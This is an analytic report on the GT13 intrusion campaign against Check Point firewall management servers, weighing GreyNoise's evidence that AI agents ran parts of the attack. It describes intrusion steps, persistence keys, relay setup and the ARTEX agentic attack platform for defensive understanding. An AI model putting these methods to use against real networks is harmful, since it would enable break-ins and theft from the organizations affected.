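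CVE-2026-93616 makes the search harder because an attacker who can run scripts as root may hide a program in the operating system, where a review of accounts and firewall rules in SmartConsole would not find it. The attacker may also have altered the server's logs, so copies on a separate machine are better evidence, provided the attacker could not reach that machine.

For these reasons Rapid7 "strongly recommends" looking for signs of a break-in even after installing the July hotfix, especially on servers that had been accessible from the internet. WiliRGasparetto's checklist includes confirming that every administrator account and application token is legitimate and that no temporary access rules remain. If the check finds an intruder, the owner has to find out when the access began, remove whatever the intruder left, and replace every password, token and key the intruder could have copied.

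A fully updated server can therefore still be under an intruder's control. Even if GreyNoise had known which updates were on the 24 servers in October, it could not have determined from that alone when GT13 got in or which flaw it used.

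## 2 October to 2 November 2026: what GreyNoise watched the attacker do

GreyNoise's record of GT13 starts on 2 October 2026, when the attacker took over a file server that had nothing to do with Check Point. The attacker left it mostly idle for more than two weeks, then turned it into the relay server. Nearly everything GreyNoise describes inside the victims' networks happened between 20 and 26 October. All times are in UTC, as in GreyNoise's post.

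### The takeover of the file server

The machine ran Rejetto HFS (HTTP File Server), a program for sharing files through a web browser. GT13 got in through CVE-2026-61500, a flaw that let an outsider become administrator without a password. NVD's *CVE-2026-61500 Detail* lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.2.0 as affected. The Hacker News' *Attackers Target Rejetto HFS Flaw That Enables Admin Session Forgery and RCE* (2026) reports that version 3.2.1 fixed the flaw in July, but nobody had installed it on this server.

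AI had a documented role in defenders' discovery of this flaw. Zach Hanley, a researcher at the security company Horizon3.ai, said the discovery involved Anthropic's Mythos model. The flaw's public record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026), dates from 13 July and credits Hanley "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". This doesn't indicate whether GT13 used AI, because by October any attacker could use a published method.

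The method had become public only a few days earlier, when the researcher Alejandro Ramos released demonstration code in late September. Horizon3.ai published more details on 30 September. VulnCheck detected attempts to exploit the flaw on 1 October and attributed them to an unnamed attacker in China. Its vice president of research, Caitlin Condon, described the activity as small-scale reconnaissance from a single address that probed VulnCheck's decoys in Japan and the United States. GT13 took over its file server on 2 October. GreyNoise does not connect GT13 with the activity VulnCheck saw.

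The attacker took over the server in less than two minutes. The first exploit traffic arrived at 13:17:45, and at 13:19:37 GreyNoise recorded requests made with administrator rights. GreyNoise inferred from those requests which flaw the attacker had used. GT13 may have looked at the server earlier, since GreyNoise's list of the attacker's addresses includes two contacts of about a second each, at 12:40 and 12:51.

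That list also shows activity on days the post's narrative skips. On 3 October GT13 used as many as 24 different addresses in a little over five hours, and GreyNoise doesn't say what for. On 5 October the attacker used the same flaw again to add a lasting login. The attacker put the public key from a cryptographic key pair on the server, and anyone who held the matching private key could then log in with full rights, even if the owner later updated HFS.

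After another short burst of activity on 6 October, the attacker's automation connected on 8 October and collected basic system information from the server, including its free disk space. Free space would matter to someone who planned to store other organizations' files there, but an attacker might run the same check on any newly compromised machine.

### From a failed download to a working relay

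The address list has no entries for the next nine days. GreyNoise writes that the lull lasted until 19 October, but six new addresses appear in the list within twenty minutes on the afternoon of 17 October. GreyNoise does not describe what happened that day.

On 19 October, at 14:53, the attacker's automation broke into the server through the HFS flaw again, although the attacker had already had a login for two weeks. GreyNoise does not know why, and wonders whether AI agents had failed to coordinate. The automation then tried to download ZULT, which appears to be Linux malware, but the download failed. The attacker checked the running programs, tried another way to reach the file and looked at the server's network settings, but did not find the cause.

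ZULT never reached the server, so GreyNoise had no working copy there to study and does not explain in its post what the program does. The attacker had tried to download it from a domain registered on 13 March 2026, which GreyNoise takes as a sign that the attacker's infrastructure existed long before October. But a domain can sit unused for months, so the date does not show that GT13 was attacking anyone in the spring.

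The attacker finally used the lasting login the next morning, 20 October. At 07:22 they set up a program on the server to receive files and did not protect it with a password. They also installed Nmap, which finds machines and open services on a network, and Chisel, which carries traffic between networks through a tunnel. Both are free tools that administrators and security testers also use.

GT13 began using fewer addresses at the same time. GreyNoise published 69 addresses that it links to ExpressVPN, a commercial service that hides customers' locations by passing their traffic through its own servers. GT13 used 63 of them by the end of 19 October and only six after that, some for a day or more at a time. The direct login may be enough to explain the change, because a login session normally keeps the same address throughout, while a program that sends many separate web requests can use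 a different address for each.

The first file to reach the relay server contained the results of a scan of network routes, run from a Check Point management server. GreyNoise had not seen anyone break into that management server, so the attacker must have had access to it already. The post also lists the file before GT13's first recorded use of the SmartConsole flaw, at 13:54 that day.

GreyNoise also says GT13 had access to the Check Point servers before it took over the file server, which would mean before 2 October. The evidence in the post does not establish this, because the file shows only that GT13 was inside at least one management server by 20 October. The attacker could have broken into it by another route in the eighteen days before that. GreyNoise says it could not cite every detail of what it saw, so it may have unpublished evidence for the earlier date.

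### Victim A, 20 to 26 October

Victim A is the only organization whose network GreyNoise watched the attacker work through in depth. In its post, GreyNoise does not give Victim A's name, country, industry or number of management servers. The totals suggest it had three, since 21 of the 24 compromised servers belonged to other victims.

GT13 had one of Victim A's compromised machines run Chisel and connect to the relay server, which opened a tunnel that let GT13's traffic enter the network through that machine. Through this tunnel, GT13 ran a script for the SmartConsole flaw, which it appears to have used to send commands to the management servers. GreyNoise says the script was "purportedly" an adaptation of the public Metasploit module.

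The tunnel may also have helped the attacker get around a restricted Trusted Clients list, because a login attempt sent through the tunnel would seem to come from a machine inside the network. GreyNoise does not say how Victim A had configured its servers.

If the script worked as GreyNoise believes, it worked on servers that still lacked an update Check Point had released three months earlier. KBY Technologies' *Check Point CVE-2026-16232* predicts that attackers will keep using old flaws against organizations that are slow to install fixes.

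Over the six days, GT13 launched more than 100 management tasks on several servers. These are orders that a server carries out as if an administrator had given them. The tasks included copying the firewall database and the internal certificate authority, making a new certificate, and unloading security policies.

The post gives exact times for only some of the attacker's actions. At 14:17 on 20 October, shortly after first using the SmartConsole flaw, the attacker began trying passwords on another of Victim A's Check Point servers. Some were common or default passwords, and others seemed tailored to Victim A. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker was guessing or knew something about the passwords Victim A used.

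A second compromised server then failed to send its data to the relay server. At 00:34 on 21 October, GT13 launched a new script, named after that machine, to move the data to the first compromised server, which could forward it to the relay. The script was written to collect passwords and other credentials, certificate authority files and the firewall configuration.

From about 03:00 to 06:30 the same morning, GT13 scanned the internal network. For most of the next five hours it ran exploit scripts against several servers, and at 11:41 it started trying lists of user names and passwords on various machines. These lists, too, contained entries themed to Victim A. The next dated event involving Victim A is from 26 October, when GT13 sent a single task to all 24 servers. The address list shows that the attacker was still active in between.

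Besides Check Point, the attacker's targets included Citrix NetScaler and Ivanti Connect Secure, which give staff remote access to company systems; VMware vCenter, which manages virtual machines; Microsoft Exchange email servers; and Oracle databases. The attacker also probed several domain controllers, which check logins on a Windows network. Controlling one would have given GT13 power over ordinary staff accounts and computers, which a firewall management server does not directly provide.

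Several of the flaws it tried were old. The Hacker News lists Exchange and vCenter flaws with CVE numbers from 2021, and one in Windows' Netlogon service from 2020. Trying them takes little effort for an attacker with ready-made scripts, and a neglected internal server may still have one of them years later.

GreyNoise reports results for only part of this work.

| GT13's actions in Victim A's network | Result reported |
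|---|---|
| Copying the firewall database and certificate authority | Described as done |
| Making a new certificate | Described as done, with no report of its use |
| Unloading security policies | Described as done, with no details of which gateways or for how long |
| Collecting data from one server through another | Script launched, with no confirmation that the data arrived |
| Scanning the internal network | Scans ran, but the findings are unpublished |
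| Trying user names and passwords | None |
| Running exploits against other internal systems | None |

The first three results are inferred from GreyNoise's wording. GreyNoise writes that the tasks "included" copying, making a certificate and unloading policies, which suggests that GT13 succeeded, but the post does not reproduce the servers' replies. An attacker can launch a task that then fails, as happened on 26 October. GreyNoise's description of these three is probably reliable, though, because it could read the files on the relay server and it plainly says when other attempts failed.

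Unloading the policies is the most surprising of the three. Copying files leaves the firewall working as before, and the owner may never notice, but an administrator could see that a policy was missing. GreyNoise does not say why the attacker did it. The attacker may have wanted to let the scans and exploits reach parts of the network that the firewall had blocked, or it may have been a mistake. The post doesn't mention any disruption at Victim A.

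GreyNoise wrote only that GT13 "probed" the other internal systems, and its summary refers to "attempts" at reconnaissance, gaining higher privileges and moving to further machines. The Hacker News also wrote of attempts. The attacker was already inside Victim A when it tried these systems, and nothing in GreyNoise's post shows that any of those exploits worked. Jones wrote that the attacker used flaws in products such as Citrix NetScaler and Ivanti "to gain access to these environments", which makes them sound like the way in, but GreyNoise's account does not support that.

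### One task on 24 servers

At 02:17 on 26 October, text files began to arrive on the relay server from all 24 management servers. Each contained error messages from the same certificate management task, which had failed on every server. GreyNoise did not see the order go out, so it knows about the task only from these replies.

GreyNoise does not explain the failure. Since the same task failed on 24 servers at 22 organizations, the fault was more likely in the task than in each server. The attacker had made a certificate at Victim A earlier that week, but Victim A's servers returned errors too. GreyNoise saw no second attempt.

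The files arrived in numerical order of the servers' addresses, which suggests that a program was working down a list. A person could have started such a program with a single command. This action reached more victims than any other GT13 took that month, and it needed very little work per victim.

Although the task failed, the files are strong evidence of a break-in because each one came from the victim's own machine. GT13 could therefore make all 24 servers run something and send the output to an address it chose. The servers also had to log in to the relay server to deliver the files, and GreyNoise concludes that each held a copy of the private key matching the public key the attacker had added to the relay. GT13 must have put those copies in place beforehand.

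One of the error messages showed that the server was set to load a hidden file whenever it started a program. GreyNoise says this may indicate an implant, meaning malware that keeps an attacker's access open. It does not say which victim the server belonged to. It reports no such sign from the other 23, but their error messages would not necessarily have revealed an implant.

### What GT13 took from each group of victims

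In its summary, GreyNoise writes that the attacker kept "command results and data stolen from 24 distinct" management servers on the relay server, but the details in the post do not show that GT13 stole firewall databases from all 24. For Victim A, GreyNoise describes the copying of the firewall database and certificate authority. For the 21 other organizations, it describes only the text files of 26 October, which held error messages, the servers' addresses and information about the failed task.

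The summary's phrase can be accurate if the stolen data came from Victim A and the command results came from all the victims. But several news accounts left out the command results. Faisal (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hackers Compromised Check Point Servers at 22 Organizations*, wrote that "data was stolen from 24 of those servers". KBY Technologies writes that the relay held both command output and stolen data, but then that the data came from 24 servers. ThreatRoundup's *GT13 Spent Weeks Inside Check Point Firewall Managers at 22 Orgs* opens with an attacker inside servers at 22 organizations, copying firewall databases and certificate authority files. It claims less about the unloading of policies, which it reports in "at least one case".

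GT13 may well have stolen more than the post shows. GreyNoise says it recorded too many commands to describe in full, and it published only a selection. The attacker also sent the order for the bulk task from other infrastructure it controlled, and could have copied files from the 21 organizations through that. An intruder able to run tasks on a management server could easily have taken its database.

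If the Lyon wholesaler were one of the 21, it would therefore know that GT13 had run a task on its management server and left a key there, but the post doesn't show whether GT13 also took its firewall rules or its certificate authority's signing key. To find out, the wholesaler would have to check its own logs, and it would be wise to replace the keys if they were inconclusive.

### 2 November: protecting the relay

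GreyNoise saw little of GT13 after the failed task until the early hours of 2 November. By then other attackers had found the relay server and were trying to abuse it. The server was easy to find because the HFS flaw was public and attackers were scanning for it.

At 02:28 GT13 ran a script on the relay server to check for CVE-2026-98432, a flaw in the way Linux handles some network traffic. It then tried to protect the server by setting Linux's built-in firewall to reject the kind of traffic that could trigger the flaw. GT13 apparently wanted to keep rivals from taking over the server. GreyNoise notes that the commands came in quick succession.

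The change did not help the server's owner, because GT13 still controlled the machine. It also addressed only one possible way in. GreyNoise does not report that GT13 updated HFS, so others may still have been able to exploit the flaw that GT13 had used a month earlier.

If several attackers were active on one server, GreyNoise had to decide which of them took each action, and its post does not explain how it did this for every event. Useful clues included GT13's constant use of ExpressVPN and, in October, an unusual label that its tools sent with their web requests. The lasting login would have been stronger evidence if only GT13 had held the private key it required, but by late October copies of that key were also on 24 victims' servers.

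The last GT13 activity that GreyNoise dates in its text was at 03:19 on 2 November, 51 minutes after the check began. GreyNoise doesn't say why its observations ended then. The owner may have cleaned or disconnected the server, or GT13 may have moved elsewhere.

### The victims and the numbers

The victims had assets in nine European countries (Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom) and eight other places (Australia, China, Hong Kong, India, South Korea, Thailand, the United States and Vietnam). One company with offices in several countries could account for several of these entries. Faisal's statement that the 24 servers themselves were "spread across 17 countries" therefore goes further than the post, which lists only where the organizations have assets.

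The organizations worked in energy, engineering, financial services, government, manufacturing, mining and transportation. GreyNoise does not say how many belonged to each sector, or which were public bodies. It describes 22 organizations as a minimum. An organization that GT13 controlled but left out of the bulk task might never have appeared in the files on the relay server.

GreyNoise measured the attacker's activity in several ways:

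| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Internet addresses used | 99 |
| Network sessions | More than 1,400 |
| Command-line artifacts (traces of typed or scripted commands) | More than 800 |
| Files downloaded, uploaded or created | More than 1,200 |
| Python scripts | At least 30 |

These figures do not measure harm. The file count includes files the attacker created or brought along, such as scripts and scanning tools, so it does not show how many documents were stolen. Many of the 30 scripts only started or supported other scripts. The post does not break down the sessions or commands by victim, and a large share probably concerned Victim A and the relay server itself.

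According to GreyNoise, all 99 addresses belonged either to ExpressVPN or to victims' compromised Check Point devices, though it inferred some of the links to ExpressVPN from neighboring addresses. A single ExpressVPN customer can move through many addresses quickly, so the 99 addresses do not represent 99 computers or people. On 19 October, GT13 used 21 ExpressVPN addresses in less than half an hour.

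Subtracting the 69 published ExpressVPN addresses from the total leaves 30, which by GreyNoise's description would belong to victims' Check Point devices. That is six more than the number of compromised management servers. Some servers may have used more than one address, GT13 may also have sent traffic through gateways, or GreyNoise may have left some ExpressVPN addresses out of its list. The post does not discuss the difference.

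### Why there are two starting dates

The post's summary gives 17 October to 2 November as the period of "confirmed attack activity", but the notes near the end say GreyNoise observed GT13's attack activity from 2 October. The post doesn't explain why the dates differ.

The most likely explanation is that GT13 took over the file server on 2 October, then returned on 17 October and began the continuous work that led to the Check Point victims. This is based on the address list, where activity stops on 8 October and starts again on 17 October. The fit isn't perfect, because the first dated sign of a Check Point victim is from 20 October. GreyNoise may have unpublished evidence from 17 October, or the summary may use a different definition of an attack.

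News accounts used both dates. Jones dated the campaign to "mid-October". ThreatRoundup gave 17 October at the start of its article and 2 October further down.

Neither date marks the beginning for the victims. ThreatRoundup advises administrators to review their management servers' logs "since mid-October" for tasks, certificate operations and policy changes that nobody had scheduled. Such a search could find what GT13 did at Victim A but could easily miss the original break-in. Finding out how the attacker got in would mean searching back at least to the spring, when Lupovis's decoys recorded what may have been the first attempts to use the SmartConsole flaw.

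## 23 November 2026: GreyNoise's argument that AI agents were used

GreyNoise mentions AI in only three places in its GT13 post: a bullet point in the summary, a remark in brackets about 19 October, and a paragraph near the end. In the summary, GreyNoise believes the attacker used language models and "agentic systems" for scanning, exploitation, tool development and automated interaction with compromised machines. Near the end, it suspects that the attacker has a "mature AI-enabled offensive apparatus" and that agents caused some of the odd events in the timeline.

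GreyNoise pictures this apparatus as a set of separate agent systems. Some turn flaws into working attacks, some search for vulnerable machines, and some break into them. The attacker can then stockpile compromised machines and decide later which to use as relays and which to treat as real targets. This would explain why GT13 took over the file server on 2 October and left it mostly idle until 19 October. But criminals were using ordinary scanners to stockpile hacked servers long before they had language models.

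GreyNoise doesn't use "believe" and "suspect" as a clear scale of confidence in the post. It only suspects that the mature apparatus exists but believes that the separate systems within it do, although the second claim is more detailed and so needs more evidence. Neither word means that GreyNoise has confirmed AI use.

### How common agents were by October

GreyNoise seems to base its belief partly on other cases. It says GT13 used AI "like most modern attacks", and if most attackers now use models, a newly discovered one probably does too, whatever the details of the case.

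Agent tools were easy to get. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published three days after GreyNoise's observations of GT13 ended, describes a platform on which the user sets an objective and AI agents look for ways to reach it. Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, 1,608 of them live and open to the public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises defenders on intrusions carried out "at machine speed" with ARTEX and similar tools. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, a post for the cloud security company Wiz, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) counted twenty newly disclosed incidents in about three weeks.

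None of these figures shows that most attacks involve AI, because that would require a count of all attacks. ARTEX is a security testing tool, so some of the 2,557 systems may have belonged to legitimate testers. All three companies also sell protection against such attacks. Their reports make GreyNoise's suggestion plausible, but evidence that AI was used in the GT13 intrusions has to come from what the attacker did.

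### The two-minute takeover

GreyNoise attributes the takeover of the file server to an "automated scanning and exploitation pipeline". It does not present the takeover as evidence of AI, though it probably draws on it in its later claim about separate systems for scanning and exploitation.

The attack depends on a calculation that nobody would do by hand, so any attacker who uses this flaw needs a program. Two minutes is not unusual for a program. An AI agent could have run it, or a person could have run it with a single command.

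GT13 attacked only days after demonstration code for the flaw became public, which suggests the use of AI agents a little more strongly. The PaperCut attacker, who used agents, took just under four hours to go from an empty workspace to a first victim. But GT13 had at least two days and working code to start from, which would have been enough for a competent programmer without AI.

The two brief contacts about half an hour before the takeover might have come from one agent system that found the server and passed it to another. They would look the same if a person had run a scan, read the results and then started the exploit.

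### Breaking in despite a working login

On 19 October the attacker's automation broke into the file server again, although the attacker had added a lasting login two weeks earlier. GreyNoise says it doesn't know why this happened, but suggests "possibly a problem with the multi-agent architecture". This is the only event for which it suggests a specific AI-related cause.

A group of agents could easily make this mistake, because each agent has only the information its harness gives it. Suppose one agent adds the login on 5 October and records it in its own notes. Two weeks later the harness starts a second agent, gives it a list of servers with the HFS flaw and tells it to install malware on them. If the list doesn't mention the login, the second agent will break in through the flaw, even though logging in would be easier. The PaperCut attacker had installed a program to store agents' memory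 between sessions, presumably to avoid such problems.

A fixed script is a simpler explanation. Its author would expect to run it against many servers, most without a lasting login, and so would have it start with the exploit every time. Two people could also have produced the duplication if only one had the private key. Or one person may have forgotten about the login or found the existing web tool more convenient.

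The rest of the timeline fits a script fairly well. All the automated visits that GreyNoise describes, on 2, 5, 8 and 19 October, came through HFS. The attacker first used the direct login on 20 October, when setup of the relay began. The automation may therefore have always used HFS, with the login reserved for whoever took over afterwards. In that case, nothing went wrong on 19 October, and the attacker had separate methods for collecting servers and using them, as GreyNoise believes, but this separation would not require a language model.

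### The failed download

After the ZULT download failed, the attacker ran three checks to find the cause. This is closer to the behavior that would identify an agent, but GreyNoise describes it as troubleshooting and doesn't link it to AI.

An agent or an administrator would react to an error in much this way, and a script could run the same three checks automatically after a failed download. The timing might help to distinguish these possibilities, but GreyNoise gives no times for the individual checks. Its address list shows no address coming into or going out of use between 14:54 and 15:09, then a burst of changes lasting almost six minutes. The pause is consistent with a person coming back after fifteen minutes to see whether the malware was working, or with a program that waits that long before testing its result. An agent could normally have read the error and reacted within seconds,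 unless it was also waiting.

### Scripts made for one target

GreyNoise believes GT13 used AI to develop tools, but it doesn't cite any comment, name or stylistic habit in the attacker's Python scripts as a sign that a model wrote them. It presents the scripts as a sample of the attacker's methods.

Single-use scripts take very little effort to produce with a language model, and the script that GT13 named after Victim A's second server could be an example. A person who writes code by hand might not bother to create a new file for one server. An agent often writes a short program for each step because it acts by running code. Many of GT13's scripts did little except start other scripts, which would also fit an agent that keeps adding small pieces without tidying up.

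Human intruders leave similar clutter, for example when someone in a hurry copies an old script, changes the target and saves it under a new name. The script for the second server mostly called two scripts that GT13 already had, one of which ran the other through the tunnel, so writing it probably took little work.

In the address list, the attacker's traffic on 20 October ends at 15:22 and resumes from a new address at 00:20 the next morning. GT13 launched the script at 00:34. If somebody wrote it after the traffic resumed, they had about fourteen minutes. A model could have written it in one minute, but an experienced programmer who was mostly joining existing parts could have finished it in fourteen. The attacker may also have prepared it during the nine-hour break.

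GT13's script for the SmartConsole flaw is another small piece of evidence that AI was used. The script was apparently adapted from the Metasploit module. Metasploit modules are usually written in Ruby, and GT13's script was in Python, so the attackers probably had to translate it. Models are good at this, and an attacker with access to one would have had little reason to translate it by hand. But programmers also translated exploits between programming languages before models existed.

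The password lists themed to Victim A are weak evidence of who or what created them. A model can generate such guesses from a company's name and website, but ordinary programs can also do it by combining the name with years and punctuation marks.

### The protective fix on 2 November

On 2 November GT13 checked the relay server for a Linux flaw and then blocked the traffic that could trigger it. GreyNoise points out how quickly the commands followed one another. It seems to be suggesting that an agent entered them, though it doesn't say so.

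An agent could have run the check, read the result, thought of a workaround and applied it within seconds, without a person having to look up how Linux's firewall works. Using a firewall rule was also sensible because it takes effect at once, while replacing the faulty part of the operating system usually means restarting the machine.

Commands arrive just as quickly when a person pastes them in. If GT13 prepared the check in advance, it probably prepared the workaround too, perhaps by copying it from a public advisory. The speed would be better evidence of an AI agent if the check had produced an unexpected result and the next command had dealt with it. GreyNoise describes nothing like this from that morning. The attacker tested for a flaw, found it and blocked it, which a script can do in three steps.

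### Other oddities

GreyNoise identifies only the second break-in as one of the "foibles in the timeline". The certificate task that failed on all 24 management servers on 26 October may be another. An agent could cause such a failure by writing a faulty script and running it on every server without testing it. But a good agent would probably read the first error message and correct the task, and GreyNoise saw no second attempt. A second attempt could have gone through the part of the attacker's infrastructure that GreyNoise couldn't see.

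GreyNoise attributes this task to an automated loop and doesn't mention AI here. The loop is the clearest example of scripted automation in the case. A careless person who skipped the test would have got the same 24 errors.

The long quiet periods in October also count slightly against a system that worked around the clock, since AI agents don't need to rest. They are weak evidence because GreyNoise was watching a single relay, and the attacker may have been using others. The attacker may also have been busy with other victims or waiting for a person to decide what to do.

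### Comparison with known agent attacks

McCarthy and Ramati describe several habits of attackers who rely on ARTEX and similar tools, and some of GT13's behavior matches. These agents tend to label their work with words like "pentest" and "recon" in the line that identifies a program to a web server, often with a task number that rises as the work goes on. GT13's requests to the file server had the word "research" in that line, but GreyNoise reports no task numbers. GreyNoise lists the label among the traces that defenders can look for and draws no conclusion about AI from it. GT13 may have copied the label from someone's demonstration code.

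The agents in Wiz's cases are also noisy and try many routes at once. At Victim A, GT13 scanned widely, tried long lists of passwords and attacked products from half a dozen makers, but many human intruders do the same. In one campaign that McCarthy and Ramati tracked, almost every request came from a different address, and the attack on a single target used more than 220 addresses. GT13's frequent changes of address before 20 October somewhat resemble this pattern, but the attacker's VPN or proxy setup determines how often the address changes, whether or not a model is involved.

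The use of common tools isn't evidence that GT13 worked without AI. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, a report for Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) found that attackers' agents also used standard tools but left distinct traces of how they operated. GreyNoise has not published any trace from the GT13 case that only an agent would leave.

### Signs of people at work

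GreyNoise says it observed hands-on-keyboard activity, but none between about 17:00 and 00:19 UTC or between 05:00 and 06:00. It doesn't say which commands a person appeared to type or how it told them apart from automated ones.

The table converts these gaps, and some of the dated events, to the two time zones that GreyNoise mentions. UTC+7 includes Vietnam, Thailand and western Indonesia, and UTC+8 includes China, Singapore and Western Australia.

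| | UTC | UTC+7 | UTC+8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gap in hands-on activity | 17:00–00:19 | 00:00–07:19 | 01:00–08:19 |
| Short gap in hands-on activity | 05:00–06:00 | 12:00–13:00 | 13:00–14:00 |
| File server takeover, 2 October | 13:17 | 20:17 | 21:17 |
| Break-in despite the login, 19 October | 14:53 | 21:53 | 22:53 |
| Relay setup, 20 October | 07:22 | 14:22 | 15:22 |
| Script for the second server, 21 October | 00:34 | 07:34 | 08:34 |
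| Protective fix, 2 November | 02:28 | 09:28 | 10:28 |

In UTC+7, the gaps look like a night's sleep and a lunch break. GreyNoise writes that the hours would make a convenient workday in UTC+7 or UTC+8, but that it knows the risks of time zone analysis and doesn't put much weight on it.

That caution is reasonable. More than 16 hours pass between the end of one night and the start of the next, which is very long for a workday but could be one person's waking hours or two shifts. The same gaps would also fit someone in UTC+6 who goes to bed at eleven, or a late riser in UTC+9. An attacker may also work at night because of a day job, or choose hours that mislead investigators. The sample is small too, as the entries in GreyNoise's address list begin or end on only twelve different dates.

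Anthropic used holidays in attributing GTG-1002 to China, but they are also of little help in attributing GT13's activity. GT13 was active on four days of the first week of October, when China has its National Day holiday. That would be weak evidence that the operator was not a Chinese office worker if the activity had been manual, but GreyNoise attributes much of that week's activity to automation.

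The automation also seems to have run during similar hours. GreyNoise gives the first and last time it saw each of the 69 ExpressVPN addresses, or 138 times. Only six of them fall in the long daily gap, five in a short burst just after midnight on 6 October and one at 23:50 on 19 October. If the activity had been spread evenly over the day, about 40 would have fallen there. The times come in clusters, so they are not 138 independent pieces of evidence, and a program that ran all night from one address would not show up in the gap. Still, they suggest that the automation mostly ran while people were around to start it.

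That would be natural for scripts, or for agents that wait for a person's approval, as the PaperCut attacker's software did at one point. It fits less well with agents that find and attack targets entirely by themselves.

The scan of Victim A's network on 21 October illustrates how people and programs may have shared the work. It ran from about 03:00 to 06:30, including the hour in which GreyNoise never saw anyone typing. Someone in Hanoi could have started it in the morning and left it running over lunch. An agent could have been choosing each new scan during that hour, but a scanning program working through a list of addresses would have been enough.

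### No named group, motive or country

GreyNoise names no group, motive or country for GT13, so it does not treat the working hours as an attribution.

The domain from which GT13 tried to download ZULT was registered with a location of Hai Phong, Vietnam, which is weak evidence of a link to that country. Vietnam is in UTC+7, and GreyNoise notes that this may be a coincidence. People who register domains for malware have good reason to give a false location. The location and the working hours support each other slightly, but an attacker who wanted to look Vietnamese could have faked both, and an attacker elsewhere in the region could have worked the same hours without intending to mislead anyone.

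Even a reliable attribution would not show whether AI was used, because state services, criminal groups and individuals have all used AI agents and also write scripts.

### Which kind of AI use fits best

GreyNoise's evidence best supports scripted automation. A program broke into the file server, and a program almost certainly worked through the list of 24 management servers. Both tasks repeat fixed steps, and neither shows that a model wrote the program or made choices while it ran.

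A model probably wrote at least some of GT13's tools. The main reason to think so is that so many programmers, including attackers, now use one. The published scripts add only a little evidence. There are many of them, some are narrow, and one appears to be a translation of public code. A person with a coding assistant would produce scripts like these in a few days, but a capable person could also produce them without one.

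The case for agents that made decisions during the intrusions is weaker. It depends mainly on the second break-in, the troubleshooting that followed and the quick fix of 2 November, each of which has an ordinary explanation. Agents would explain all three at once, which supports the case, but a small team with good scripts would too, and GreyNoise saw people at work.

These uses can overlap. A person might have asked an agent to get data out of Victim A's second server, the agent might have written the script named after that server, and the person might have checked the result. From the relay server, GreyNoise would have seen a new script and then the command that launched it, just as it would have if the person had done everything alone.

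### Evidence that GreyNoise has not published

GreyNoise's GT13 post doesn't name a model or harness, publish prompts or agent logs, or estimate how many agents there were. It also cites no confirmation from a company that runs a model. Investigators of other attacks have had such material. For example, in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analyzed prompt logs for Cisco Talos.

GreyNoise has also published more about agents when it had more information. In its report on the PaperCut attacks, it specified the harness, the model and the number of agents, and put "AI-Orchestrated" in the title. The title of the GT13 post doesn't mention AI. The reports most likely differ because GreyNoise could follow the PaperCut attacker's preparations but saw GT13 mostly through a relay.

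GreyNoise may know more than it has published. It had many of the attacker's files, but it shows excerpts from only seven of at least 30 scripts. The others could include comments in a model's typical style, or notes from one agent to another. GreyNoise may have withheld details to protect victims, since it was still working with governments to notify them. But it doesn't make even a general statement such as "several scripts contain instructions to an AI agent", which would not have exposed any victims.

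GreyNoise has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells threat data and lists of addresses to block, and it advertises its products partly by arguing that AI lets attackers exploit new flaws sooner. It also runs a benchmark, the *AI Cyber Index*, which tests 46 models on defensive tasks such as reconstructing attacks. GreyNoise may therefore be quick to see AI in an ambiguous case, but it also has more practice than most at recognizing it. It was fairly restrained in this post, keeping AI out of the title and presenting its claims as beliefs and suspicions.

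Independent researchers do not appear to have published any assessment of the AI claim by early December. The available accounts of GT13 take the claim from GreyNoise, though some journalists stressed its limits. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры захватили 24 сервера Check Point в 17 странах*, a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab, wrote that there was no direct proof yet that the attacker had used any particular model. ThreatRoundup called AI use an unconfirmed assessment. Neither reported having seen the attacker's files. An outsider would need those files to test the claim, or at least the exact times of errors and the commands that followed.

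## 24 November to December 2026: how Check Point, governments and the press responded

Check Point responded to GreyNoise's post through the press within two days. On 24 November, Faisal wrote that the company had not yet made a public statement. By the next day, Check Point had told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers used the SmartConsole flaw, according to ThreatRoundup. Check Point's threat intelligence director also spoke to The Hacker News. KBY Technologies paraphrases the director as saying that the activity involved a flaw Check Point had already disclosed and patched, and that neither the vulnerability nor the technique was new.

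Good evidence supports this. When GT13 first used its script at Victim A, on 20 October, the fix had been available for 90 days and the Metasploit module for more than seven weeks. By late November, ThreatRoundup also counted three demonstrations of the attack on the code-sharing site GitHub and a template for a vulnerability scanner. The ZULT malware, the possible implant on one management server and the original way in may be exceptions, since nobody has published an analysis of them.

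Check Point's reported remarks don't mention AI. An AI agent can carry out a known technique as well as a person can, so the remarks neither support nor contradict GreyNoise's suspicion. They draw attention to customers who had not installed the update, which suits Check Point because it made the faulty software. KBY Technologies calls the remarks fair, but finds it uncomfortable that a flaw that had a fix in July was still useful to an attacker in October.

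### How GT13 first got in

GreyNoise could not determine when or how GT13 first entered the management servers. It saw the attacker use the SmartConsole flaw only at Victim A, where GT13 already had access. Check Point's statement that the attackers "used" the flaw could refer to that later use, to the original break-in or to both.

The two accounts agree if Check Point meant only the activity that GreyNoise had watched. In that case, neither company has explained the first entry. According to ThreatRoundup, Check Point said GT13 had adapted the Metasploit module, a detail that also appears in GreyNoise's post. Check Point may therefore have been commenting on GreyNoise's findings rather than on an investigation of its own.

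Alternatively, GT13 may have used the same flaw to gain the earlier access that GreyNoise inferred. On a server without the July update, an attacker can use the flaw to get a new administrator login at any time.

The date of the break-ins would then matter. If GT13 broke in during September, the owners had failed to install an available update, as Check Point's reply implies. If it broke in before 22 July, they had no update to install, although a restricted Trusted Clients list could have stopped an attack from an outside address. Check Point told Help Net Security in July that the attacks had affected a "handful" of customers, so if all 22 organizations were already victims by then, the company had missed most of them.

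GT13 may also have got in some other way, for example with a stolen password or through another machine on the victim's network. The management server had other serious flaws, including the zero-day that Antipov mentions, which Check Point fixed in September. An attacker who got in by one of these routes could have adopted the SmartConsole script later as a convenient way to run tasks. GT13 may not have used the same route into all 22 organizations.

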